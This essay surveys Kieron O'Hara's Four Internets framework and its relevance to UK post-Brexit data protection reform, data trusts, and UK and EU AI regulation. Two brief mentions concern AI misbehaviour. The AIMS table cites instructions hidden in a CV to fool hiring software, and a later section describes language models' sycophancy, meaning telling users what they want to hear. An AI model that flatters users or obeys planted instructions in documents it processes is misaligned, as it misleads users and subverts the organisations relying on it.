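# Kieron O'Hara on UK digital and AI policy and regulation

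## O'Hara and the four models of internet governance

Kieron O'Hara is a philosopher and political writer on technology, and an emeritus fellow in Electronics and Computer Science at the University of Southampton. With Wendy Hall, Southampton's Regius Professor of Computer Science, he developed the Four Internets framework, which describes four rival ideals of internet governance, each backed by a powerful state, region or industry. The framework is relevant to three choices British governments have faced since the country left the European Union (EU) in 2020: how far to change the data protection law they inherited, how to regulate artificial intelligence (AI), and where to stand between the American, European and Chinese approaches. O'Hara has written more about the ideals than about particular British laws, so readers have to work out what the framework implies for many British questions.

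His other books deal mostly with trust, privacy and conservatism. They include *Trust: From Socrates to Spin* (2004) and *The Spy in the Coffee Machine* (2008), which he wrote with Nigel Shadbolt about the end of privacy. In *Conservatism* (2011) he defended a "small-c conservatism", which his entry in Inventaire, an online book database, defines as a knowledge principle plus a change principle. Roughly, the first is that nobody understands a complex society well enough to foresee all the effects of a reform, and the second is that reformers should therefore proceed with care. He also wrote a 2011 report on privacy and open data for the Cabinet Office, and until 2015 he chaired a panel on crime and justice data for the Ministry of Justice and the Home Office.

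O'Hara has also had links with two centre-right British think tanks. His University of Southampton staff profile, *Kieron O'Hara*, lists him as a research fellow of the Centre for Policy Studies and an associate fellow of Bright Blue. A Bright Blue profile from about 2019 also lists him as an associate fellow. Both profiles call him an associate professor, so they predate his emeritus post. The links may have lapsed, since his biographical note in the Atlantic Council's *Five AI management strategies*, an article he and Hall published in 2025, mentions neither think tank.

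### From engineering to ideology

O'Hara and Hall first set out the framework in *Four internets* (2018), a paper for Chatham House and the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. They condensed the argument in a 2020 article for the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, then extended it to a book of more than 300 pages (Hall and O'Hara, 2021), both also titled *Four Internets*.

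No single company or government runs the internet. It consists of hardware, protocols (the rules by which machines exchange data) and agreements among companies, public bodies and non-profit organisations. In an extract from the book in WBUR's *Enter the 'splinternet'*, O'Hara and Hall describe the internet as resilient but surprisingly delicate, because some of the agreements holding it together are quite informal.

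In an essay for Bright Blue, O'Hara wrote that such a network has two technical requirements. It must be decentralised, so that anyone can join and nobody is in charge, and it must give each connected device a unique Internet Protocol address, so that others can send data to it. Decentralisation also lets the network grow, because traffic does not pile up at a central point, and open standards allow different systems to work together. None of this was inevitable, and in the 2020 article O'Hara and Hall recall a time when a customer of the online service AOL could not easily email a customer of its rival Prodigy. They credit the change since then to political and philosophical decisions as well as technical ones.

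O'Hara and Hall then argue that design choices reflect values. Vinton Cerf, who co-designed the internet's basic protocols, distinguished the layers that move data, where protocols ignore content, from a "virtual political layer" above them, where people read the content and judge it. Cerf worried that restrictions in the political layer would affect the layers below. O'Hara and Hall share this worry but deny that the lower layers are neutral. They argue that judging a network only by how efficiently it moves data assumes that content doesn't matter, yet efficient transfer is not good when the data are hate speech, a virus or sensitive personal information.

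Openness therefore has drawbacks. People acting sensibly in their own interests can damage shared goods, and the identification on which the network depends is a potential threat to privacy. Governments, courts and companies have responded to these problems in different ways. Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, sees states defending their sovereignty, and he expects the economic benefits of a connected network to keep it whole. O'Hara and Hall agree that "fragment" is the wrong word for what is happening, but they are less confident that the network will stay whole, and they find sovereignty too narrow an explanation. They argue that the major powers are promoting models for the whole internet as part of their foreign policy, and that engineers, firms, lawyers and campaigners also have political aims for it.

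In *Four internets*, O'Hara and Hall (2021) argue that four of the many ideals of the internet are prominent because technical standards put them into practice and influential political bodies back them. The backers all gain from staying connected, so the four ideals coexist in what the 2020 article calls an "uneasy armistice".

### The four models and the spoiler

The definitions below combine the 2018 paper, the 2020 article and the Bright Blue essay.

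| Model | Value put first | Typical rules | Main backer | Merit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Free flow of information | Open standards, no central authority, equal treatment of traffic | Silicon Valley's pioneers | Efficient communication; a voice for many people | Harmful and private material flows freely too |
| Bourgeois | Civility and rights | Data protection, competition and copyright law | The EU | Protects privacy and other public goods | Possibly less innovation |
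| Commercial | Property | Contracts and market prices, with little regulation | Washington DC | Innovation, useful free services, vast networks | Oligopoly and commercial surveillance |
| Paternal | Social order, as the authorities define it | Censorship, monitoring, bans on certain uses | The Chinese government | Protects security and social cohesion | State surveillance; at the extreme, no tolerance of dissent |
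| Spoiler | Defiance of authority | None of its own; hacking and disinformation | Parts of the Russian state and its nationalist allies | None, in O'Hara and Hall's view | Spreads mistrust and weakens the other four |

In 2018 O'Hara and Hall called the Chinese ideal "authoritarian". They later changed the label to "paternal", which covers a wider range, from governments that nudge citizens towards healthier choices to governments that jail their critics. The 2020 article adds that all governments find the ideal attractive to some extent. O'Hara and Hall also first tied the Commercial model to Republicans in Washington. By 2020 they were tying it to the Supreme Court, reasoning that the Court's position had stayed the same under presidents of both parties.

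The Open and Commercial models are the easiest to confuse, since both are largely American and distrust government, but they differ on net neutrality, the principle that a company providing internet access must treat all traffic alike, without slowing some of it or charging extra for it. The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from restricting speech. Supporters of the Open model infer that the government should also stop private companies from interfering with the flow of information. Supporters of the Commercial model reply that the network belongs to the provider, and that the government would violate the provider's own freedom of speech by dictating what it carries. O'Hara and Hall read the Supreme Court as taking the Commercial view, which leaves the matter to the contract between provider and customer. By the same reasoning, the "walled gardens" of the technology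 giants, closed services that users cannot easily leave with their data and contacts, are the legitimate property of the firms that built them. O'Hara and Hall cite the economist Joseph Schumpeter here, who held that society should tolerate near-monopolies if they innovate.

The Bourgeois and Paternal models both restrict openness to protect public goods, but they differ in who defines the good and what an individual can do about it. In the Bourgeois ideal, civil society and the law keep behaviour decent, and people hold rights that courts enforce. O'Hara (2021), in *Four Internets*, calls this "positive, managed liberty". In the Paternal ideal, the authorities decide which results are good and steer people towards them. China and the EU both have data protection law, but European law protects individuals by limiting what organisations may do with their personal data, while Chinese law, in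 O'Hara's description, keeps data about citizens available for government use. Paternal measures can also fail by their own standards. Uganda taxed internet connections to discourage gossip, and subscriptions fell sharply.

The main instrument of the Bourgeois model is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law that since 2018 has regulated how organisations collect, use and share personal data and has given people rights over data about themselves. It also binds firms outside the EU that offer goods or services to people inside it. O'Hara and Hall describe it as perhaps the model's "most powerful weapon", and they note that some European regulators use it to spread European values abroad. Brazil passed a similar law, and the heads of Apple and Facebook each raised the possibility of harmonising the world's laws around the GDPR. Lawyers and political scientists call this the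 Brussels effect, in which firms and governments outside the EU adopt EU rules, often because the European market is too big to give up and a single standard is cheaper to run than several. The GDPR also encourages encryption as good practice, which gives developers a reason to build it into their applications.

Practitioners of the Spoiler model, unlike advocates of the other four, have no internet of their own to propose. They rely on other people's networks to make every motive look impure and every truth look like a matter of opinion. O'Hara and Hall named the model after Moscow because parts of the Russian government, with nationalists in the private sector, have taken the technique furthest, though they remark that the CIA are "hardly amateurs in the game". They do not equate the model with Russian policy, since the Russian government also wants business and social stability at home.

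### A test case: harmful posts

In its Online Harms White Paper of 2019, the British government proposed rules obliging platforms to remove harmful posts. In their 2020 article, O'Hara and Hall mention the white paper just after the GDPR, in their account of the Bourgeois model. They do not say how supporters of the other models would respond to such rules, but their definitions imply fairly clear answers.

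A supporter of the Open model would oppose the rule because information should flow and readers can judge it for themselves. They would also dislike a platform voluntarily deleting lawful posts. A supporter of the Commercial model would oppose the rule as an intrusion on the platform's property and speech, but would defend the owner's right to delete anything, since users who object can go elsewhere.

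The rule's supporters also disagree with one another. From a Bourgeois point of view, the rule is acceptable if a statute defines the harm, the person who wrote the post can appeal, and courts can overrule the regulator. A Paternal government mainly wants the material removed. It would define harm itself and could stretch the definition to cover criticism of the government. Spoilers would probably exploit the rule by reporting their opponents' posts in bulk and then citing the removals as proof of censorship.

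Support for the rule therefore does not show which ideal a government holds. The appeal procedure and the definition of harm are better evidence, though even they can leave the answer unclear. In their 2025 article for the Atlantic Council, O'Hara and Hall define the Paternal internet as one where certain outcomes are prohibited, and give political speech and pornography as examples. A duty to remove harmful posts fits that definition at least as well as the Bourgeois one, although five years earlier they had grouped the British proposal with the GDPR. A single law may contain elements of both.

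### Are the labels too neat?

The obvious objection to the framework is that it reduces untidy politics to four categories and ties each to a city. The reviewer in ZDNET's *Four Internets, book review* questions the cities, noting that the open internet had many birthplaces besides San Francisco and that an American may well see the big technology companies as products of Californian libertarianism, not of Washington. But the reviewer adds that these companies spend their lobbying money in Washington, and that the commercial internet would not exist in its present form without favourable policy there. On this reading, O'Hara and Hall are describing policy and ethos, not who invented what.

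They go further in their own reply, treating the models as ideal types, deliberately simplified patterns that no real country matches. In the Atlantic Council article they say that governments use the models alongside one another and settle the conflicts through politics. *Four Internets*, the 2018 paper, extends this to single organisations on its closing page, with examples. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, has long championed openness, but his Solid project, in which people keep their data in personal stores and decide who may read them, serves aims such as privacy and human rights that are closer to the European Commission's. Neelie Kroes, a former European commissioner, joined an advisory board at Uber and later criticised Margrethe Vestager, one of her successors, for ordering Apple to pay back taxes to Ireland.

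This deals with the complaint about places. But if every government mixes the ideals, calling a policy Bourgeois or Commercial describes the reasoning behind it and gives only weak grounds for predicting what the same government will do next. O'Hara and Hall do claim that governments have clear preferences among the models, but those preferences can change, even in the place that gave a model its name. In *The politics and ideology of the EU AI act*, O'Hara and Hall (2026) argue that the EU has regulated AI differently from data protection. The framework is more useful for sorting the arguments over a particular rule than for classifying countries by the ideals they hold.

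It also does not tell a government which model to choose. In the 2020 article, O'Hara and Hall find merit in all four models, but none in the Spoiler, and they doubt that anyone can force the models' backers to agree. They want principles of governance that accept a range of views about the internet's role in society, preserve open standards, and protect human dignity and privacy, but they leave the content of those principles to be worked out. They suggest that the treatment of data about individuals and groups may be decisive, including whether companies and governments can keep exploiting it at the present rate without losing the public's trust.

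## Data protection and data sharing after Brexit

When Britain left the EU, it inherited the GDPR, and ministers had to decide how much of it to keep. Keeping it would let personal data keep flowing freely from the EU, but Britain would be applying rules it no longer helped to write. Relaxing it might save organisations money and let them do more with data, but the EU might then restrict the flow. In O'Hara and Hall's terms, ministers were deciding how far to move from the Bourgeois model towards the Commercial one. O'Hara appears to have published no direct comment on the reforms that followed. He has written about the related problem of how to make people and organisations willing to share data, and his answer affects the arguments for both keeping and relaxing the GDPR.

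### How an adequacy decision works

EU law restricts the export of personal data from the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). An adequacy decision lifts the restriction for one country. To qualify, the country must have safeguards "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, according to the European Commission's *Commission renews decisions to allow for the free and safe flow* (2025). They need not be identical. Zach Meyers and Camino Mortera-Martinez point out in *The three deaths of EU-UK data adequacy* (Centre for European Reform, late 2021) that New Zealand obtained a decision in 2012 although its law was in various respects less strict than the GDPR.

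Without a decision, each business has to find its own legal way to transfer data. The simplest is to add ready-made data protection provisions, called standard contractual clauses, to its contract with the recipient. The business must still assess, case by case, whether the data need further protection.

Suppose a Manchester firm runs the booking system for a French hotel chain and wants to send the guests' records to a contractor in a country the EU has not approved. The adequacy decision lets the records reach Manchester freely, and British law then governs the next transfer. If the British government has not approved the country either, the firm needs contractual clauses or another safeguard. If the government has approved it, British law lets the firm send the records without further formality, though its contract with the hotel chain may still forbid this. The guests' data could then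 pass through Manchester to a country where the hotel chain could not freely have sent them itself.

The Commission would worry more about the British approval than about the one firm. Its adequacy decisions assume that data stay protected after they leave the approved country, so approved countries generally recognise only one another. The Commission tolerates small exceptions, such as Switzerland's recognition of Monaco, but a route to a large unapproved country would be more serious. It could respond by withdrawing adequacy from Britain, which would also affect firms that never send data beyond Europe.

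In 2021 British ministers hoped to open data-transfer routes to the United States, Australia, Singapore, Dubai and Colombia, none of which then had an EU adequacy decision. They have since moved more cautiously. The UK Government's *Towards a sustainable multilateral and universal solution for international data transfers* describes "data bridges", the UK's equivalent of adequacy decisions, with South Korea and, from 12 October 2023, with certified American organisations. The EU had already approved transfers to both, so neither bridge created the back door that Meyers and Mortera-Martinez feared.

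They also thought Britain could lose its adequacy status in court. The European Court of Justice has twice struck down adequacy decisions covering the United States, partly because American authorities could make companies hand over Europeans' data for national security reasons. British intelligence agencies have similar powers. While Britain was a member state, the court's objections to those powers could not interrupt the flow of data, but now they can.

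### From the UK GDPR to the 2025 Act

Britain changed very little at first. The American law professor Paul Schwartz finds that the government kept the GDPR mainly because of market forces and the Brussels effect. The UK GDPR replaced the EU version in 2021, with the same key principles. On 28 June that year, the European Commission adopted its adequacy decision, with an unusual clause that it would expire after four years unless the EU renewed it.

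The government soon announced that it wanted to change the law. ITPro's *UK reveals post-Brexit data reforms alongside flurry of international agreements* quotes Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible, promising a "Brexit dividend" and rules based on "common sense, not box-ticking". A consultation paper, "Data: a new direction", followed in September 2021. In *What now for UK data protection laws?*, Peter Church (2021) judged it incremental, but some of its proposals went further. One would have ended people's automatic right to human review of a decision made entirely by software, such as the refusal of a mortgage. Another would have let a minister reject the data protection regulator's guidance. Meyers and Mortera-Martinez expected Britain to lose its adequacy decision over proposals like these, whatever the state of its relations with the EU.

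The government introduced a first bill in July 2022 and paused it when Liz Truss became prime minister. That October Michelle Donelan, the new minister, told the Conservative conference that Britain would replace the GDPR altogether. Instead, the government published a second version of the bill in March 2023 (Emily Carter, *UK data protection reform*, 2023). That version lapsed at the 2024 election. The Labour government revived parts of it in a new bill, which became the Data (Use and Access) Act on 19 June 2025.

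The Act amends the UK GDPR but keeps its structure. The largest departure from EU law concerns automated decisions. EU law allows an organisation to leave a significant decision about a person entirely to software only if the person explicitly consents, a contract makes it necessary or a law authorises it. The Act adds other grounds, potentially including the organisation's own "legitimate interests", though it keeps tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. According to the UK Government's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, organisations must still tell people about such decisions, let them challenge the outcome and provide human intervention. Ministers kept this safeguard, which the 2021 consultation had proposed to weaken.

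The ICO's *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)* (2025), guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, describes several smaller changes:

- Organisations using data for certain recognised purposes, such as public security, no longer have to weigh the benefit against the effect on the people concerned.
- Scientific research can include commercial research, and people can consent to a broad area of research instead of a single project.
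- Websites can set some low-risk cookies without asking.
- An organisation answering a person's request for their own data need only make reasonable and proportionate searches.
- Organisations must acknowledge complaints about their use of data within 30 days, which is a new duty.

All the data protection provisions were in force by 19 June 2026. The law firm Clifford Chance advises in *UK data reform* (2025) that a business complying with EU privacy law will in most cases comply with British law too. A company that trades in both the UK and the EU can therefore ignore much of the new freedom the provisions give.

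Some lawyers thought even these changes were risky. In March 2025 the barrister Eleonor Duhs warned that the bill endangered the free flow of data (Duhs and Deen (2025), in *The Data (Use and Access) Bill, risks to the free flow*). The Commission extended the old decision by six months to study the amended law, and on 19 December 2025 it renewed adequacy until 27 December 2031, with a review after four years. Meyers and Mortera-Martinez had written that adequacy would "almost certainly not endure". So far they have been wrong, perhaps because ministers dropped or softened some of the plans that worried them most. Their point about the courts still stands, since judges can strike the decision down despite the Commission's approval.

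### O'Hara on data trusts

O'Hara's contributions to this policy area came before the reforms. *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (O'Hara, 2018) is his response to a government call for evidence about a new body that would advise on ethical problems raised by AI and other uses of data. Five months later he published a longer paper on data trusts, which are arrangements for sharing data under agreed ethical, technical and governance rules.

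Wendy Hall put data trusts on the government's agenda with a 2017 report on the British AI industry, written with Jérôme Pesenti. The report recommended data trusts as a way for organisations that hold data to share it with organisations that could use it to develop AI, but did not specify how a trust should be structured. In *Data Trusts*, O'Hara (2019) proposed that a data trust should work within existing law to provide "ethical, architectural and governance support for trustworthy data processing".

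The proposal depends on the difference between trust and trustworthiness. An organisation is trustworthy if it can be relied on to handle data properly, whereas trust is other people's belief that it will. People may misjudge whether a company is trustworthy. O'Hara argues that a data trust constrains its members, because it cannot legalise an illegal use of data and will usually add obligations beyond the law. It also liberates them, because organisations that others see as trustworthy get better access to data.

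A hospital that wants to let an AI developer use its chest scans to train software that detects lung disease has to satisfy data protection law first. In *Data Protection by Design*, Stalla-Bourdillon, Thuermer and colleagues derive a sequence of steps from the GDPR. Following these steps, the hospital would define the purpose, identify a legal basis, remove details the developer does not need, such as names, and set a date for deleting the data. It would also check that the records are accurate and used fairly, limit who can see them, and log what happens to them.

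A data trust would add its own rules. On ethics, a panel of patients might forbid the developer to use the scans for pricing insurance, even where the law would allow it. The architecture might let the developer train its software on the hospital's computers without taking away a copy of the scans. For governance, an independent board could approve each new use and inspect the logs. The developer would have less freedom than the law gives it, but if the rules satisfied patients and doctors, fewer would object and other hospitals might join. The developer could then end up with more scans than if it had insisted on its legal rights.

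In the same paper O'Hara observes that most work on data trusts had concentrated on the people described in the data, such as patients, though everyone involved in AI has reason to care about trust. The hospital may fear that the developer will resell the scans, and the developer may fear that the hospital has labelled them badly. Data that identifies no one can also be sensitive. For example, a hospital might hesitate to release its surgical death rates.

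O'Hara defines a data trust by what it does, so a set of contracts could serve as one. It need not be a trust in the legal sense, in which trustees hold property for the benefit of others. Hall and Pesenti had likewise written that a data trust was "not a legal entity or institution". Lawyers writing for the Open Data Institute in 2019 went further and called trust law unsuitable. They argued that trustees must act for the beneficiaries, so a trust set up for the hospital's present patients could not approve research that would help only future ones. They also thought that limits on trustees' profits would deter organisations hoping to gain from sharing data.

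Lau, Penner and Wong (2019), in *The Basics Of Private And Public Data Trusts*, reject both objections. English law treats useful research as a charitable purpose, so a charitable trust could support it. A trustee may also be a beneficiary, as long as it is not the only one, and the rule on profits applies only to unauthorised or secret gains. If they are right, the hospital could use a legal trust but would not have to.

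Three years later, in *Privacy, privacy-enhancing technologies & the individual*, O'Hara (2022) was more doubtful about one version of the idea, in which a trustee manages people's data with those people as the beneficiaries. He concluded that structural obstacles make it hard for a thriving range of such trusts to reach critical mass, and he thought the same of apps built on Solid, Berners-Lee's system of personal data stores. The hospital has an easier task, since it already holds thousands of records and does not need to recruit patients one by one. But the label may win trust that the arrangement does not deserve. The PHG Foundation's *Are data trusts trustworthy?* notes that many health data schemes have names that imply trustworthiness, such as "trusted research environment", although their rules and limits differ.

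### The arguments over divergence

Supporters of divergence argue that lighter rules would cut costs. Church doubted some of the government's motives but agreed that the 2021 consultation raised valid questions about the UK GDPR's cost and effectiveness. Opponents reply that losing adequacy would also be expensive. According to the Centre for European Reform, the government estimated that it would cost £1 billion in lost trading revenue and £420 million in compliance over five years. Many firms would also keep following the GDPR to sell to the EU, so they would save little.

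These figures amount to about 0.1 per cent a year of the output of Britain's digitally intensive industries, and a large enough gain elsewhere would outweigh them. But supporters of divergence would have to show where that gain would come from. In 2021, with the GDPR still in force, only the United States and China had more technology companies worth over $1 billion than Britain did. O'Hara's work does not support either side's argument about costs.

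O'Hara's work is more relevant to the second argument, that looser rules would release data for innovation. He accepts that AI depends on data, and in his Bright Blue essay he called the European data market "highly regulated and fragmented". His 2019 paper, however, gives a reason to doubt that weaker protection produces more data, because people who distrust an organisation may refuse to share. This is an inference from his account of data trusts, which did not discuss the GDPR reforms. It applies best where people can refuse. Patients can often keep their records out of research, but users of a dominant social network have much less choice, and the network can collect their data whether they trust it or not.

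The 2025 Act makes O'Hara's point more relevant to the hospital. It confirms that commercial research can count as scientific, so it is clearer that a developer can rely on the research rules. If this makes patients uneasy, the hospital will need stronger voluntary commitments to keep their confidence, and some of the limits on developers will come from the data trust rather than the law.

Opponents of divergence also point to lost influence. An essay published by the Federal Trust argues that Britain, as a member state, would have helped write EU data rules and, through the Brussels effect, the rules of much of the world. This is a reasonable argument against Brexit but a weak one against divergence, since keeping the EU's rules would not restore Britain's vote on them. It could even support divergence, because a country that stays aligned must follow rules made by others.

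The essay's better argument is that reforms would be either pointless or catastrophic. Small changes would not be worth the effort, large ones would end adequacy, and the EU could copy any British rule that gave firms an advantage. The Commission's renewal of adequacy shows that some reform is possible without losing it. It is harder to show that reform is worthwhile for exporters, given Clifford Chance's advice, but a British charity or hospital with no European customers can use the new freedoms at once. If the EU copies a good rule, British firms lose their advantage but have one fewer difference between UK and EU rules to manage.

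O'Hara's conservatism would probably favour amending the GDPR, as the 2025 Act does, over replacing it, as Donelan promised, because amendments are easier to reverse if they turn out badly. He need not defend every part of the GDPR, which was itself an ambitious reform only a few years old. He regards privacy as a public good, which is a reason to keep legal protection rather than leave each person to bargain alone. But in his 2022 report he found that data protection rights had not corrected the imbalance between individuals and the technology giants. On that view, keeping the EU's rules intact would preserve the flow of data without giving people much more power over the companies that hold it.

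## AI regulation: what to regulate and for what purpose

Britain inherited a detailed data protection law from the EU but no general law on AI, so ministers had to decide whether to write one. O'Hara's main advice to governments in that position, which he and Hall gave in a 2025 article for the Atlantic Council, is to be clear about what a rule is for before drafting it. That article and *Five AIMS*, a report for the Paris university Sciences Po by Hall, O'Hara and Noro (2025), both restate the Four Internets as Artificial Intelligence Management Strategies (AIMS). O'Hara and Hall see the same ideals at work in AI and the internet because AI depends on the internet for training data, computing power and access to users, and internet companies lead its development.

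The last column of the table applies their definitions to software that screens job applicants. The example is not theirs.

| Strategy | Purpose | What a supporter might want from a hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Open AIMS | Shared innovation for the public good | Published code and test results that any employer can reuse |
| Bourgeois AIMS | The benefits of AI, but only with rights and civility secure | Checks during development, and an appeal for rejected applicants |
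| Paternal AIMS | Limits on what AI applications may bring about | A ban on shortlists that the government considers harmful |
| Commercial AIMS | Profit, with markets and investors judging where it lies | Freedom to buy whichever tool finds good staff cheaply |
| Hacking AIMS | Power against authority | Ways to fool the tool, such as instructions hidden in a CV |

### Three questions about a proposed rule

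In the same article, O'Hara and Hall ask of any AI rule whether AI is really responsible for the harm, which kind of AI causes it, and which part of the technology to regulate. These questions would arise if, for example, a retailer's screening software shortlisted 30 per cent of the men who applied and 18 per cent of the women because it marked down applicants with gaps in employment.

Employers discriminated before they had software, and the Equality Act 2010 applies whether or not they use it. A practice that puts women at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless the employer can show that it is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. O'Hara (2026), in *The Sense and Nonsense of AI Ethics*, treats bias as a practical problem rather than an ethical priority. Developers can look for better data or adjust the algorithm to avoid unwanted results. He also complains that the American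 doctrine of disparate impact, which resembles the British rule, does not account for the fact that a procedure may be selecting for something desirable, such as creditworthiness. British law partly addresses this complaint by letting the employer defend the criterion. A retailer that screens out applicants with gaps in employment has no defence if those gaps do not predict poor work.

AI may still add a harm of its own. If hundreds of employers buy the same tool, an applicant it marks down could be rejected for every job she applies for, whereas if one prejudiced manager rejects her, another might still hire her. Equality law is poorly suited to this problem because it mostly deals with one employer at a time.

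The tool's risks depend on the kind of AI it uses. A classifier trained on the retailer's past hires would repeat the firm's old preferences. A large language model that summarises each CV might invent a qualification. A rule written for chatbots could fail to cover the classifier, and O'Hara and Hall warn that focusing on today's generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other data) will miss a "moving target".

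O'Hara and Hall list applications, models, the technology used in development, infrastructure and training data as possible targets of regulation. The retailer's use of the tool is the easiest to regulate, since the retailer is in Britain and keeps records of whom it rejected. O'Hara supplies an argument for starting there. Neural networks are hard to explain, but an organisation carries out any "decision" they produce and has to justify what it does. It owes people an explanation of why the result serves its goals, and why those goals are legitimate, more than an account of the calculation.

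This works well for the retailer only if it knows that the tool penalises employment gaps, because otherwise it cannot defend the criterion or drop it. To find out, it would need to compare results for men and women, and probably have the vendor rerun the same CVs with the gaps removed. A rule about use therefore needs to include some duty on the vendor to help. Data protection law adds a safeguard for applicants when software alone makes the decision, under amended rules that Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* dates to 5 February 2026.

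### The British approach

Since 2022, British policy has focused on how AI is used and avoided regulating the technology itself. The government told existing regulators to supervise organisations' use of AI lightly, which it called the pro-innovation approach. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes the British approach as less cautious than the EU's but more willing to address risks than the American one.

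A March 2023 white paper gave the regulators five principles to apply: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. It proposed no new regulator and, at first, no legal duty to follow the principles. After consulting, the government confirmed the plan in February 2024, offered £10 million to improve regulators' skills, and asked the main regulators to publish their strategies by the end of April. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) endorsed the approach in its reply. According to Bird & Bird's *AI regulation in the UK*, the CMA also identified more than 90 partnerships and investments linking Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia to other AI businesses, which a single-sector regulator would have had no reason to map.

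In its 2024 response, the government conceded that developers of the most capable general-purpose systems might eventually need binding rules. Labour promised such rules after winning that year's election, but had introduced no bill by February 2026. That month the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, restated the policy in a written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He described AI as a general-purpose technology and said that regulators should deal with the "vast majority" of systems at the point of use.

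The exception to this focus on use is the AI Safety Institute, which the government founded in November 2023, around the time of its Bletchley Park summit. The institute tests advanced models, often before release, but relies on developers' cooperation and cannot block a product. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and directed it towards crime and national security, and away from bias and freedom of speech. As far as his published work shows, O'Hara has not commented on the change, but it matches his priorities, since he lists cybersecurity and defence among the "real problems" of AI ethics.

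O'Hara has made little more than one direct remark on British AI regulation. In the Atlantic Council article, he and Hall say that Britain and the United States have "legislated minimally", while China is strongly concerned and the EU is somewhere in the middle. They make this comparison without criticising Britain. Hall and Ben Hawes wrote most of the papers on British AI policy in the University of Southampton's *Publications and policy papers*.

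The Five AIMS allow a fuller assessment of the approach, though only by inference. Fairness and redress are Bourgeois aims, while the lack of new duties on developers is closer to the Commercial strategy. The approach also clearly identifies the application as the component to regulate, which is sensible if harm mostly depends on context, as it does in hiring.

### Gaps between regulators

Critics say that no existing regulator is responsible for some harms. Holmes (2026), a Conservative peer, calls the policy voluntary and "partial" and wants a cross-cutting AI law based on principles and outcomes. His bill, first introduced in 2023, would create an AI Authority to look for gaps in regulators' responsibilities. Hiring is one of the gaps. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, pointed out in 2023 that regulators do not comprehensively monitor recruitment. Even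 where the law is clear, an applicant who suspects the retailer's software may have to go to the Information Commissioner about her data and the Equality and Human Rights Commission about discrimination.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has been looking into the same problem. At one session it asked how far existing law protects people's rights where organisations use AI, and what a future law would need to add. *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026) records that on 4 February 2026 the committee questioned both of those regulators and Ofcom, the communications regulator.

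Narayan responds to the general criticism by arguing that a technology with so many uses is best regulated by those who know each use, and that the government is working with regulators to improve their capabilities. This is fairly convincing for hiring, since a new AI regulator would know less about discrimination than the equality commission does. O'Hara and Hall's question about the source of the harm also supports the government's case. If nobody supervises recruitment properly, applicants rejected by people suffer as well as those rejected by AI. Better enforcement of equality law would help both groups, while an AI law would help only those rejected by AI.

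The reply is weaker when a model itself is dangerous, before any regulated organisation has used it. More money for the equality commission would not help in that case.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU did write a general law, the AI Act of 2024, which sorts systems by risk and bans a few uses such as social scoring. Its most detailed rules apply to a high-risk tier that includes hiring software, and cover training data, documentation and human oversight. Yadav (2025), in *The European Union A.I. Act 2024*, thinks the Act could become a template for other states but criticises its rigid categories and uneven standards for assessing risk.

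In a September 2026 article in the *European Data Protection Law Review*, O'Hara and Hall use the Five AIMS framework to show how the EU has moved away from its data protection practice, to criticise the Act, and to consider whether it will repeat the Brussels effect.

O'Hara and Hall's 2025 definitions suggest what may have changed, though this reading is an inference, not the article's own account. The GDPR applies the same principles whatever the technology, and individuals can enforce their rights under it. The AI Act is closer to product safety law. Most of its duties fall on the companies that build and deploy AI, and it gives a rejected applicant few new rights. Its checks on development are Bourgeois, because O'Hara and Hall associate the Bourgeois strategy with the development process. Its bans on particular uses are Paternal by the same definitions, even if they are meant to protect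 rights.

The Act's history shows the moving-target problem. The first draft, from 2021, focused on uses, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. A list of high-risk uses will need similar changes.

A second Brussels effect is also less certain than the first. A company selling hiring software in London and Paris would probably build one product to the European standard. But the developer of a large model can release it in Europe later or with fewer features, as several American companies have done. British employers might therefore get European safeguards in their hiring software without getting them in the underlying models.

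### "Pollucination" and the race to general AI

By 2026 O'Hara was paying more attention to the companies that build AI. O'Hara and Hall (2026), in *Pollucination*, argue that the rush to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, defeats its own purpose. Their argument has four steps:

1. Generative AI tests its output against its own model more than against the world, so it makes errors that it cannot easily detect.
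2. The pursuit of AGI requires ever more data, so the output of one generation of systems becomes training data for the next, errors included.
3. Competition makes safety seem less important, and the companies together spoil the data they all depend on.
4. The competition rests on false premises, so the companies are not trapped by rational self-interest and could behave better.

O'Hara and Hall start with two theories of truth. On the correspondence theory, a statement is true if it matches the facts. On the coherence theory, as *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) summarises it, a belief is true if it fits consistently into a wider system of beliefs. O'Hara and Hall compare deep learning, in which a neural network finds patterns in data, to the correspondence theory, because people set the problem and connect the answer with reality. For example, a network that looks for tumours learns from scans that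 doctors have labelled. By contrast, a language model produces text that fits its model, which they connect with hallucination (confident invention) and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

The contrast is sometimes less sharp. The retailer's classifier uses ordinary deep learning, but it learned from past hiring decisions, which may have been bad. Developers can also tie coherence to facts. *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments* (2025) accepts that language models are unreliable at determining what is true, because they sample from mostly conventional wisdom. It proposes a system that must treat established facts as true and tests other claims for coherence with them.

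Mathematics is a harder case for O'Hara and Hall. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad by writing proofs in Lean, a program that checks whether each step follows from the ones before. By 2026 AI systems were also producing computer-checked proofs of research results. Lean rejects a faulty proof however well it fits the model's patterns. Generative AI can therefore produce new and reliable knowledge when something outside the model checks its output.

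O'Hara and Hall could reply that mathematics is the subject where coherence is most nearly enough, because Lean checks a proof against axioms, not the physical world. That reply would preserve the distinction but narrow the claim to say that generative AI is unreliable mainly where checking is slow, expensive or impossible. For example, no program can check whether an applicant will be good at a job.

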